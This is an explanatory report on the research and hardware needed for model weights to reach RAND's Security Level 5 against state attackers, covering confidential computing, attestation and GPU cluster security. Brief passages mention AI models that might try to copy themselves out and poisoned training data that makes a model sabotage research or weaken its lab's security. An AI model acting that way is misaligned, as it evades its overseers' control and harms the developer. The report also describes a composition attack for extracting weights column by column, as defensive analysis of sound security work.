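# The Research and Development Needed Before AI Model Weights Can Be Protected Against the Most Capable States

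## What Security Level 5 asks for and how weights are exposed today

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection for the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. The American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) drew up the levels to give AI companies and governments shared terms for discussing security. A system at SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. Part of the difficulty is that some of the necessary equipment does not exist in usable form, such as AI chips whose memory stays secure even when an attacker has the chip in a laboratory.

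### Why a copy is enough

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the learned numbers in that series. Training adjusts them, for weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the output becomes useful. The finished weights hold most of what the company paid for.

RAND chose to study weights and leave other secrets aside because so much value is concentrated in them. Its 2024 report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the research. A thief with the weights avoids all of these expenses and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might infer the architecture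 from the structure of the weights.

A stolen copy also escapes the company's control. Laboratories restrain their models partly by filtering requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. None of these measures work on a copy running on someone else's machines, and the new owner can retrain it to remove the refusals the laboratory trained into it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on laboratory security, describes a different kind of breach, in which a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor. A company can end that kind of access by cancelling a password, but it cannot disable a stolen copy. RAND points to past leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral that nobody could undo, though it is sure of only one of the two as a case of a leading model escaping.

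RAND put the size of frontier model weights in the terabytes. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. RAND treats this size as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. But the advantage is limited, because two terabytes cross an ordinary one-gigabit line in about four and a half hours and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. A bigger advantage may be that hardly anyone needs to read the weights. Users and most researchers need only the model's answers, so a laboratory can in principle keep the weights on a few machines behind a narrow interface.

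### Attackers and levels

To determine how much protection is enough, RAND first sorted attacks by the resources behind them. It interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, and defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level corresponds to one class.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of a single operation | Level meant to stop it |
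|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 |
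| OC5: top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency may run many OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a laboratory faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on both a state's capabilities and how badly it wants the laboratory's model. RAND also cautions that the classes are thresholds on a continuum, and the dollar figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

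The SL5 Task Force has made the fullest public attempt to turn the top row into requirements. It is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on security engineers from the frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), defines OC5 as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the target with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use state-level infrastructure and access that their institution has built up over decades.

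In that definition, the attackers' expertise and long-standing access matter more for hardware than their money does. If their expertise is years ahead, the defender has to assume that they know of unpublished flaws in products that passed every available test. If their access goes back decades, they may have a foothold at a supplier before the laboratory places its order.

Thiergart and colleagues expect such attackers to use every route: insiders, tampered components, break-ins, network attacks, and side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions. Their design uses a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated zones for the systems that handle the protected weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically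 signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent bulk theft even if the other defences fail. The rooms follow American government rules for facilities that hold classified intelligence, the racks are shielded against stray emissions, and nobody enters the inner area alone.

RAND addressed only theft of the weights, while the Task Force's draft also covers preventing sabotage, protecting research secrets, and containing AI models that might try to copy themselves out. Theft still shows most clearly what the hardware must do, because one can trace where the weights go.

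### The path of the weights through a data centre

Take the two-terabyte model and suppose that a laboratory wants to put it to work in a typical data centre, without special protection.

The weights are first stored as files on servers. The laboratory encrypts them and keeps the key in a separate system, so someone who steals a drive cannot read them. The weights are best protected at this stage, and the protection relies on mature technology.

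An ordinary server, called the host, loads the weights onto the accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation. In a common arrangement, the host reads the encrypted files over the network, obtains the key and decrypts the weights into its own main memory, where they are unencrypted for the first time. The operating system can then read them, and so can an administrator with full rights or an intruder who has gained the same rights through a flaw in any of several large pieces of software.

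The host then copies the weights across the circuit board into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the accelerator's package. Without further measures, the weights are unencrypted both as they cross the board and while they are in the HBM. A host may hold the weights for minutes while it loads them, but the HBM holds them for as long as the model is in service, which can be weeks, because the chip reads them again for each new piece of text. From the HBM, the weights pass into the computing cores, where they are hard to keep encrypted because existing methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a frontier model.

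One accelerator cannot hold the whole model. If each has 200 gigabytes of HBM, the weights fill ten of them, and running the model takes more memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore split the model, giving each chip either some of the layers or a slice of every layer. This offers a little protection, since breaking into one chip yields only a fraction of the weights. But a single host commonly controls several accelerators, and a popular model runs in many identical copies, so a patient attacker can collect different parts from different machines.

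Because the work is split, the chips must constantly exchange data over interconnects, the fast links within and between racks. While a model answers questions, most of this traffic consists of intermediate results. The weights themselves cross the links when an operator loads many copies at once, and during training, when the chips have to synchronize their shares of the model. Unless the operator has equipment that encrypts the links, this traffic is also in plain form, on cables and switches that a technician can touch. During training, the system also regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, which ordinarily passes back through the host before it reaches encrypted storage.

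So the weights are exposed in the host's memory, on the connection to the accelerator, in the accelerator's HBM and cores, and on the interconnects. Thiergart and colleagues want to limit that exposure to the inside of the accelerator. In their design, the data are encrypted at their origin and only the accelerator decrypts them. It encrypts them again before sending anything where the host can reach it. The interconnects carry only encrypted traffic, and the memory and cores, where the data must still be unencrypted, have physical protection against tampering.

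### Confidential computing, attestation and the root of trust

A computer's operating system normally manages all of the machine's memory, so it can read all of it. In a rented data centre, so can the owner's control software, which runs underneath the customer's operating system. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this access. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and blocks everything outside it from reading its contents, including the operating system and the machine's owner. A TEE is meant to protect data during use, whereas ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit.

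Isolation helps little if the laboratory cannot tell a genuine TEE from an imitation. An attacker could write a program that behaves like a TEE, wait for the laboratory to send the key to the weights, and keep the key. Attestation addresses this problem and works roughly as follows.

1. The laboratory's key server sends the distant machine a fresh random number.
2. The machine's hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded, adds the random number, and signs both with a secret key that belongs to that one chip.
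3. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, which establishes that a real chip produced it. The random number rules out an old answer that somebody recorded and replayed.
4. The server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it releases the decryption key in a form that only the isolated area can open.

All of this depends on the chip's secret key. A component called the root of trust guards the key and takes the first measurements when the chip starts. Someone who extracts the key from a single chip can sign false statements in that chip's name, and the key server may then release the weights to a machine with no isolation.

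Even with these mechanisms in place, a laboratory still depends on its trusted computing base, which is every component that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Confidential computing removes the data centre's staff and most of the host's software from that base, but the chip's designers, its factory and its firmware remain. This is an excellent improvement for a bank renting cloud servers. It also removes a good part of the problem against an OC5 attacker, but a hard part remains because such an attacker may have spent years getting inside a supplier.

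Commercial products also fall short of the Task Force's design. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators offer confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that the accelerators' memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the host's processor. They add that the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks, so buyers have no assurance of protection if someone opens the machine.

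### Where the laboratories stand

On December 4, 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, who once served on the staff of the US National Security Council and has examined the practices of both laboratories, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate, putting frontier companies broadly at SL3.

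Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to any precise score, because many of the controls that separate one level from the next are invisible from outside. It is a weaker objection to the broader finding, much of which Anthropic had already conceded. Faisal recounts that in a risk report in August 2026, the company placed two kinds of attacker beyond its present safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. According to Anthropic, every other frontier developer falls short of that standard too. *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account by Κυανούρας (2026), reports that Anthropic accepted in its response to the newspaper that it must invest more against advanced state threats, and called the protection of the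 strongest models a matter of national security that needs public and private cooperation.

The exact level is therefore uncertain, and the evidence on OpenAI is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources and outside observers. If the estimate is about right, both companies can expect to hold off an operation costing around $1 million, while SL5 assumes an opponent with a thousand times as much. More will and money would close part of this gap. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. According to Mehta, Rosen says this would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers, and restricting what employees can reach. Rosen expects such measures to slow the development of new models.

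## What analysts say cannot yet be built

A laboratory could take every step Rosen describes, accept the delays, and still fall short of SL5. RAND drew up a benchmark for each of its levels, listing the measures it considered the minimum for a system at that level. The SL5 benchmark includes everything in the four lower ones and adds seventeen measures. In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

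Most of the seventeen measures are expensive and unpleasant but not technically new. Armed guards protect the site, staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables, and nobody works on the system alone. There is no procedure for recovering a lost key. Governments already protect some of their secrets in this way. The judgment that this level of protection cannot yet be built rests mainly on the few measures that depend on equipment nobody had built.

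### An isolated network or a sealed device

One of the two ways RAND allows a laboratory to keep the weights is on a network with no outside connection. Very little data may leave the network, and several people must approve each transfer. Engineers can train and study a model there, and intelligence agencies have long run similar networks. But customers cannot reach the model, so the arrangement does not suit a company that sells access over the internet.

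For models in regular use by customers or staff, RAND proposes a sealed device based on the hardware security module (HSM), which banks and the companies that certify websites use to guard secret keys. A bank sends in a transaction, and the module signs it with the key inside and returns only the signature. In RAND's version, the weights stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware permits only two operations: answering requests and fine-tuning, a limited round of further training. The device has no command for reading out the weights, so even the head of the laboratory cannot obtain a copy. RAND considered this far more robust than its other options but knew of no existing implementation.

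Model weights are harder to protect than cryptographic keys because of their scale. A key fills a few thousand bytes at most and can be used by one chip, while the weights of a two-terabyte model are around a billion times larger and many accelerators have to work on them together. RAND left open whether one sealed device may copy the weights to another when demand rises, and how the devices would keep their weights synchronized during training. It also had no settled way to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a very large number of the model's answers, or from the gradients, the correction signals that fine-tuning produces. Nor did it settle how strong the casing must be. It asked for "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic equipment, but that standard has only four levels. It also advised laboratories to seek guidance from national security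 agencies.

Several other measures need new equipment. For the hardware components most critical to the weights' security, RAND wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design does what its specification requires. To defeat side-channel attacks, external connections would add random noise and delays, and the model would take the same time to process every request. The SL4 benchmark, which SL5 includes, calls for simple special-purpose hardware at every external connection and an audit of the source code behind all hardware. RAND described GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap in such audits.

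RAND also wants eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. Buying eight products is not enough, because a single flaw in a chip's root of trust can defeat every product that relies on it.

### Development without new research

RAND wrote that many of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, but also that it had avoided solutions that require novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. Both statements can be true if research means finding out whether something can work, and development means building it once that is known. For example, hardware security modules (HSMs) have guarded keys for decades, so a device that uses a secret without revealing it is not a new idea, but someone still has to build one for AI.

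This reading covers most of the benchmark, but I would not apply it to leaks through answers and gradients, where it is unclear what any device could prevent and still be useful.

RAND called for more research and development so that production models could meet SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, calls for government-backed research into secure components, protection of whole clusters against physical and side-channel attacks, and confidential computing suited to AI. The aim is to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level Technology Readiness scale, which means that a technology works in realistic test conditions. That target implies that much of this hardware has not yet reached that stage.

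According to Nevo, the US government already has some technology for resisting tampering that it has declined to share because it is sensitive. In those cases, industry may need permission to use existing technology more than it needs to develop its own. Nevo's proposed national sprint also includes a new data centre, since no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

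### From a list of measures to a chip contract

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is more specific about what the chips must do. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills some of them and adds guidance but leaves the original text in place, so a laboratory that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change. For example, one control requires hardware to separate "security domains" that the organisation chooses. The Task Force names the accelerator and the host as the domains, and adds that the accelerator must control the barrier between them, so that even an administrator with full rights on the host cannot disable it.

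The draft has 43 controls and is deliberately incomplete. It concentrates on requirements, such as those for buildings, chips and trained staff, that a laboratory must plan for years ahead to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. Later versions will add the rest, mapped from the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. Thiergart and colleagues updated the online edition in June 2026, but it remained version 0.1. The following month, NIST (2026) put the overlay on the agenda of a workshop on AI data-centre security, along with a RAND standard for SL3.

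Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to require six features in their accelerator contracts: a root of trust with an identity fixed at manufacture, memory isolation controlled by the chip itself, encrypted interconnects, checks on code before it runs, attestation, and protection against tampering. The chip must also block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting the results before restoring that access. Accelerators must verify one another directly, because a compromised host could pass on false identities.

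Chip designers have to include the hardware features before tape-out, when they freeze the design and send it for manufacture, because software added later cannot replace all of them. A laboratory that asks for these features once the chip is on sale will probably have to wait for a later generation.

Even a chip with all six features could leak weights through code that the laboratory has approved. In RAND's example, a program that returns a single weight can reveal the whole model if someone runs it once for every position. Thiergart and colleagues worry about composition attacks, in which a compromised host chains permitted operations together to get data out. One remedy, demonstrated by a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, is firmware that runs operations only in an approved sequence. Another is to merge many operations into larger programs, called fused kernels, and check that these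 do not leak alone or in combination. Fused kernels need no help from the chip maker but may complicate the laboratory's software. The Task Force does not yet know whether either remedy is practical for training and for research into a model's inner workings.

Software for tying weights to hardware is arriving before the hardware that SL5 needs. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from OPAQUE, locks weights to approved machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

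### What the Task Force does not know

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also doubt whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If these links cannot be secured, large transfers between Weight Enclaves would have to be made on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

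The remaining uncertainty is malicious data. An attacker might plant text or code in the training material that later causes a model to sabotage research or weaken its own laboratory's security. The Task Force requires laboratories to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it, but concedes that sophisticated attackers can defeat the best available detectors and that breakthroughs are needed. RAND could avoid measures that need novel research partly because it dealt only with theft. Preventing sabotage as well adds at least one requirement that depends on a scientific advance.

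The question of whether suitable accelerators will exist in time appears only in an appendix, among the additional open questions. It deserves more prominence because the plan to keep weights safe from a compromised host depends on those chips. Without them, a laboratory would have to rely more on the physical security of its building, its staff and the limit on outgoing bandwidth.

The Task Force's main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the most valuable models work internally, so it does not have to solve RAND's problem of serving customers from a sealed device. This approach would not help a company that wants to sell access to its best model. The internal version is not on course to be ready in time either. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an outline of the project, the SL5 Task Force considers it likely that automated AI research will arrive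 before SL5 on the default path.

The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier laboratories, designing simple custom hardware where necessary, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The prototype may answer some of the open questions, since it can test isolation, inspection and the effect on researchers' productivity. However, simple components will not replace a frontier accelerator.

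### Would SL5 be enough?

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. The missing hardware would be unnecessary if the first group is right, and it could not meet the goal of SL5 if the second group is right.

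Secrecy probably explains some of this spread. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so people without access to classified information have to judge from a few unrepresentative cases. The optimistic extreme looks weaker than the pessimistic one. RAND scored eight of its 38 types of attack as beyond the reach of OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5, and there is no particular reason to expect a defence designed for OC3 to stop them. But the scores are rough averages of expert opinion, so they cannot settle the matter. The experts did agree overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, which RAND considered feasible in the near term.

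The pessimistic view also has supporters outside RAND's panel. In an online discussion of the security levels, someone who had worked in formal security replied that state-proof security does not exist. The usual answer is that SL5 is meant only to thwart most top-priority operations. Another participant took this to mean an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail over two years. The sceptic thought even that was unreasonable to expect for a file in constant use, and predicted that laboratories would reject the strict isolation and supplier rules and adopt weaker substitutes. Better hardware might prove the sceptic wrong about the odds, but laboratories could still reject the rules.

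### What each missing piece lacks

A piece lacks science if no known method would work. It lacks engineering if people understand the principle but have not made it work at the scale of an AI cluster. It lacks a product if the technology exists but laboratories cannot buy a suitable version, and it lacks a buyer if suppliers could provide it but no customer has pressed them hard enough. The published lists do not use these categories, so the last column is this report's judgement.

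| Missing piece | Who names it | What it mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing for accelerators and whole clusters | RAND, Nevo, Thiergart and colleagues | Engineering |
| Sealed, HSM-like device for running models | RAND | Engineering, plus science on leaks through answers and gradients |
| Accelerators that resist physical tampering | RAND, Nevo, Thiergart and colleagues | Engineering; a product where governments already have the technology |
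| Defence against composition attacks | Thiergart and colleagues | Engineering |
| Formally verified hardware for key components | RAND | Engineering |
| Side-channel defences suited to AI | RAND, Nevo | Engineering |
| Special-purpose hardware that limits what leaves the protected network | RAND, Thiergart and colleagues | A product |
| GPUs and network cards with audited source code | RAND | A buyer with enough influence over the vendors |
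| Reliable detection of malicious data | Thiergart and colleagues | Science |
| Long-distance links that the most capable states cannot break | Thiergart and colleagues | Unclear: encryption devices are on sale but may not be enough |
| A data centre built to SL5 | Nevo | A buyer, and much of the hardware above |

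## Confidential computing across a whole GPU cluster

Laboratories can already buy GPUs that support confidential computing. NVIDIA introduced the feature in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and developed it further in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. SL5 requires more from confidential computing than ordinary cloud use does, because an intelligence agency may control the host and a frontier model runs on many GPUs at once.

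### How a protected GPU starts

NVIDIA has published little about how confidential computing works inside its GPUs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's start-up by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers and comparing the results with its patents. On their machine, the customer's software ran in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. An AMD processor isolated this virtual machine from the rest of the server. The trusted computing base grows as the H100's start-up proceeds.

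1. The GPU boots. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its own firmware, and then on the firmware that manages the rest of the GPU. The customer is trusting NVIDIA's signing keys, the chip's design and the factory.
2. The GPU and its driver agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the customer now also trusts the host's processor and the operating system in that machine.
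3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and hides nearly all the control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions, and 1,042 still returned a value other than zero. NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do.
4. A program in the virtual machine attests the GPU. It follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any have been revoked, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from another NVIDIA service. If everything matches, the customer can declare the GPU ready, having added those services to the list of things to trust.
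5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks them for tampering and decrypts them into its protected region. Results return by the reverse route.

The weights then sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind the firewall. Blackwell keeps this basic scheme and adds encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

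Gu and colleagues also found leaks in the traffic. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but much of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not, so a hostile host could follow what the driver was doing and might make the GPU skip or repeat commands. The duration of some transfers revealed their size. None of these weaknesses exposes the weights, but the researchers could not assess the path that carries a program's own data, including the weights, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

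### Why the host's processor is a weak point

The confidential virtual machine holds the data before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. The manufacturers can fix such flaws only once they know about them, and an OC5 attacker may find them first.

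*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two ways to extend confidential computing to accelerators. In one, the accelerator has its own trusted execution environment (TEE). In the other, the operator attaches an accelerator without a TEE to the processor's TEE, so that nothing else can reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the second approach is not fully secure, partly because data travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

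An accelerator with its own trusted execution environment (TEE) can still depend on the host to protect the weights. With the H100, the host's processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the system needs a TEE on each, and breaking either one exposes the weights. The SL5 Task Force wants only the accelerator to be able to obtain the key. The host would then forward encrypted data that it cannot read, and the accelerator's TEE would be enough.

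Most researchers have also built on the processor's TEE. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, examined 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and found that 42 rely on a processor TEE. It classifies the designs by whether the components that control the protection are on the host, on the accelerator or its connection, or on both. The H100 counts as an accelerator-side design even though it needs a confidential virtual machine to operate, so the label is a poor guide to whether a design would remain secure if the host were compromised. Reusing an existing design would also be hard, because 43 of the 51 support only one type of accelerator and only 12 have published source code.

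### Removing the host from the trusted base

In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built a version of confidential computing that trusts only the accelerator. They used a Huawei Ascend 910A, an AI chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, and changed its firmware and software but not its hardware. By their count, only two earlier designs had removed the host from the trusted base entirely.

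The host copies the encrypted model and the encrypted request into the accelerator's memory and orders it to start. The accelerator first deletes the entries that let the host reach that memory. It decrypts the data only after its memory manager confirms the deletion, and it aborts if the deletion fails. When the model finishes, the accelerator encrypts the answer and only then gives the host access to the part of memory that holds it. Thiergart and colleagues later wrote this sequence into their draft standard.

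The host still decides which operations the accelerator runs, and this makes composition attacks possible. For example, a layer of a model multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x*. Every request needs multiplications like this, so any list of approved operations must include them. A hostile host can supply an *x* with a one in the first position and zeros everywhere else. The result, *Wx*, is exactly the first column of *W*. An ordinary copy operation moves it to the output, and the host then shifts the one to the second position and repeats the process. A matrix with 10,000 columns takes 10,000 rounds, and every operation carries a valid signature. In a cruder variant that Dhar and colleagues discuss, the host tells the accelerator to look for its answer at the address of the weights.

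Ascend-CC counters this by fixing the order of operations in advance. The model's owner computes a cryptographic checksum over the sequence of programs that make up the model. The host chooses where in memory to put each program and reports the addresses to the user, who authenticates them with a secret key. Once the host has lost access, the accelerator checks the waiting tasks against those addresses, then checks the programs and their order against the owner's checksum. It decrypts the weights only after these checks pass, so an added, missing or rearranged task stops the process while the weights are still encrypted. The accelerator also blocks copying anything back except the model's output.

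This suits a finished model that performs the same sequence of operations for every request. It doesn't suit research in the interactive mode of PyTorch, the most common software for building models, because each operation goes to the chip as soon as the researcher's program reaches it, leaving no complete sequence to approve beforehand. An approved sequence can also be unsafe if the audit missed a flaw. Ascend-CC doesn't cover side channels or users who try to reconstruct a model from its answers.

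The other remedy, fusing kernels, gives the host fewer pieces to rearrange, because the host cannot redirect the values passed between merged operations. If one kernel covered everything from the request to the next word of the answer, the host could no longer stop after a single layer and collect *Wx*. Verification looks manageable for a handful of kernels that serve one model. But training has to write out checkpoints, and studying a model's inner workings requires reading its internal values, so the verifier must decide which disclosures to permit for each.

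Thiergart and colleagues cite a working prototype for ordered tasks but none for verified fused kernels. A laboratory using fused kernels would also still depend partly on the chip maker, because the accelerator must block all other code. On Blackwell, that check depends on the processor's TEE.

### From one GPU to a building

When a model is split over several GPUs, the links between them also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those links out of their study. With Hopper, NVIDIA assigned a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treated the links among them as private. That is reasonable when the threat is another customer, but it does not protect against a technician with access to the cables.

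Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this feature on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Two GPUs inside one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the rate at which a single program could move data between the virtual machine and a GPU. Two customers could also use separate groups of GPUs on the server at the same time, and each could see only its own group.

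The switches between the GPUs are a weaker part of the design. A host program called Fabric Manager controls how data is routed through them. A customer can attest the GPUs and check that the links are healthy, but cannot verify Fabric Manager's code, its configuration or the routes it has set. A compromised host could therefore misroute traffic. Encryption should make the diverted data useless if each GPU agreed its keys with the right partner, so it is very important that GPUs can verify one another without the host's help.

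Network cards in AI clusters normally read GPU memory directly, but Blackwell GPUs block this when confidential computing is on (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Data moving between servers must instead go from the GPU to its host's processor, then to the other host's processor, and then to the other GPU. This route is slow, and it passes through the two processor TEEs that an SL5 design is trying to do without.

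An industry standard called TDISP is meant to remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine control a GPU or network card directly, with end-to-end encryption of the traffic between them. Intel, AMD and Arm have each designed a processor feature to support TDISP, but the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. TDISP would improve speed more than trust, because the virtual machine and the processor it runs on would still be in control.

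The Task Force does not let Weight Enclaves in different buildings connect directly over a network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could still train a model together by exchanging their updates once a day on encrypted drives. Current methods for training large models need far more frequent exchanges.

### Attesting thousands of devices

In practice, a GPU needs to verify only the devices it exchanges data with. A group of eight has 28 pairs, while verifying every pair among 10,000 accelerators would take about 50 million checks. For connections beyond the group, a laboratory could run a central verifier that examines each device and issues it a short-lived certificate. This is much simpler, but it makes the verifier one of the most valuable targets for an attacker, because whoever controls it can admit any device.

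NVIDIA's attestation procedure also relies on online services, but an SL5 network has no outside connection. The laboratory would have to import the reference values and the lists of revoked certificates, and protect the channel it uses to import them. The laboratory's information about revoked devices would always be somewhat out of date.

Large clusters lose GPUs regularly, so staff will repeat parts of this process throughout a training run. Each replacement has its own identity key, which NVIDIA burned in at the factory. The operator must approve that identity, attest the new GPU, set up fresh keys with the host and the neighbouring GPUs, and load the weights again. Loading alone can be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of 59 gigabytes, onto one B300 with the standard software, though they cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential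 computing. Larger set-ups are also immature. Yin and Wang could not complete their test of all eight GPUs as one group because Fabric Manager held outdated records.

An attacker could also use a repair to introduce a genuine GPU with altered wiring. It would pass attestation, which checks the device's identity and firmware but not its physical condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a related danger with retired software. If an old version with a known flaw is still allowed to obtain the decryption key, an attacker can run it again and use the flaw to get at the model. Operators who replace a component must therefore be as careful about revoking the old one's permissions as they are about granting permissions to the new one.

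### What the newest racks offer

NVIDIA aims to address several of these gaps with the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, including all NVLink connections. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. These are the vendor's own descriptions, and they leave unclear whether a customer can now attest the routes through the switches.

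If the encryption works as advertised, a laboratory could run several copies of a two-terabyte model within one rack without sending the weights across an unprotected link while the model is in use. Training a frontier model takes many racks, so it still depends on the network between them.

Customers using the rack must still trust the host processor. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA says the Vera processor's confidential computing makes a rack-scale TEE possible. Customers no longer have to trust Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA, but they now depend on one company for the GPUs, the processors and the links. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's demand for independent layers of security.

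AMD's processors provide the confidential virtual machine in systems like the one Gu and colleagues tested, and its SEV-TIO feature is the counterpart to TDISP. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and offers a service called Confidential Space, which releases data only to attested programs. Amazon and Microsoft offer comparable services. All of these still rely on a processor TEE or the cloud company's own control system.

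### What the protection costs

The speed of a protected GPU depends mostly on how often data leave it. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed with confidential computing on. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both are confidential-computing companies with some interest in reporting small slowdowns, but both teams also published unfavourable results.

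In the table, the slowdown for answering requests is the loss of output per second, except for Ascend-CC, where it is the added time per request. For training, the slowdown is the added time per step.

| Task and model | Hardware | Load | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
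| Answering, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token answers | 4 B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
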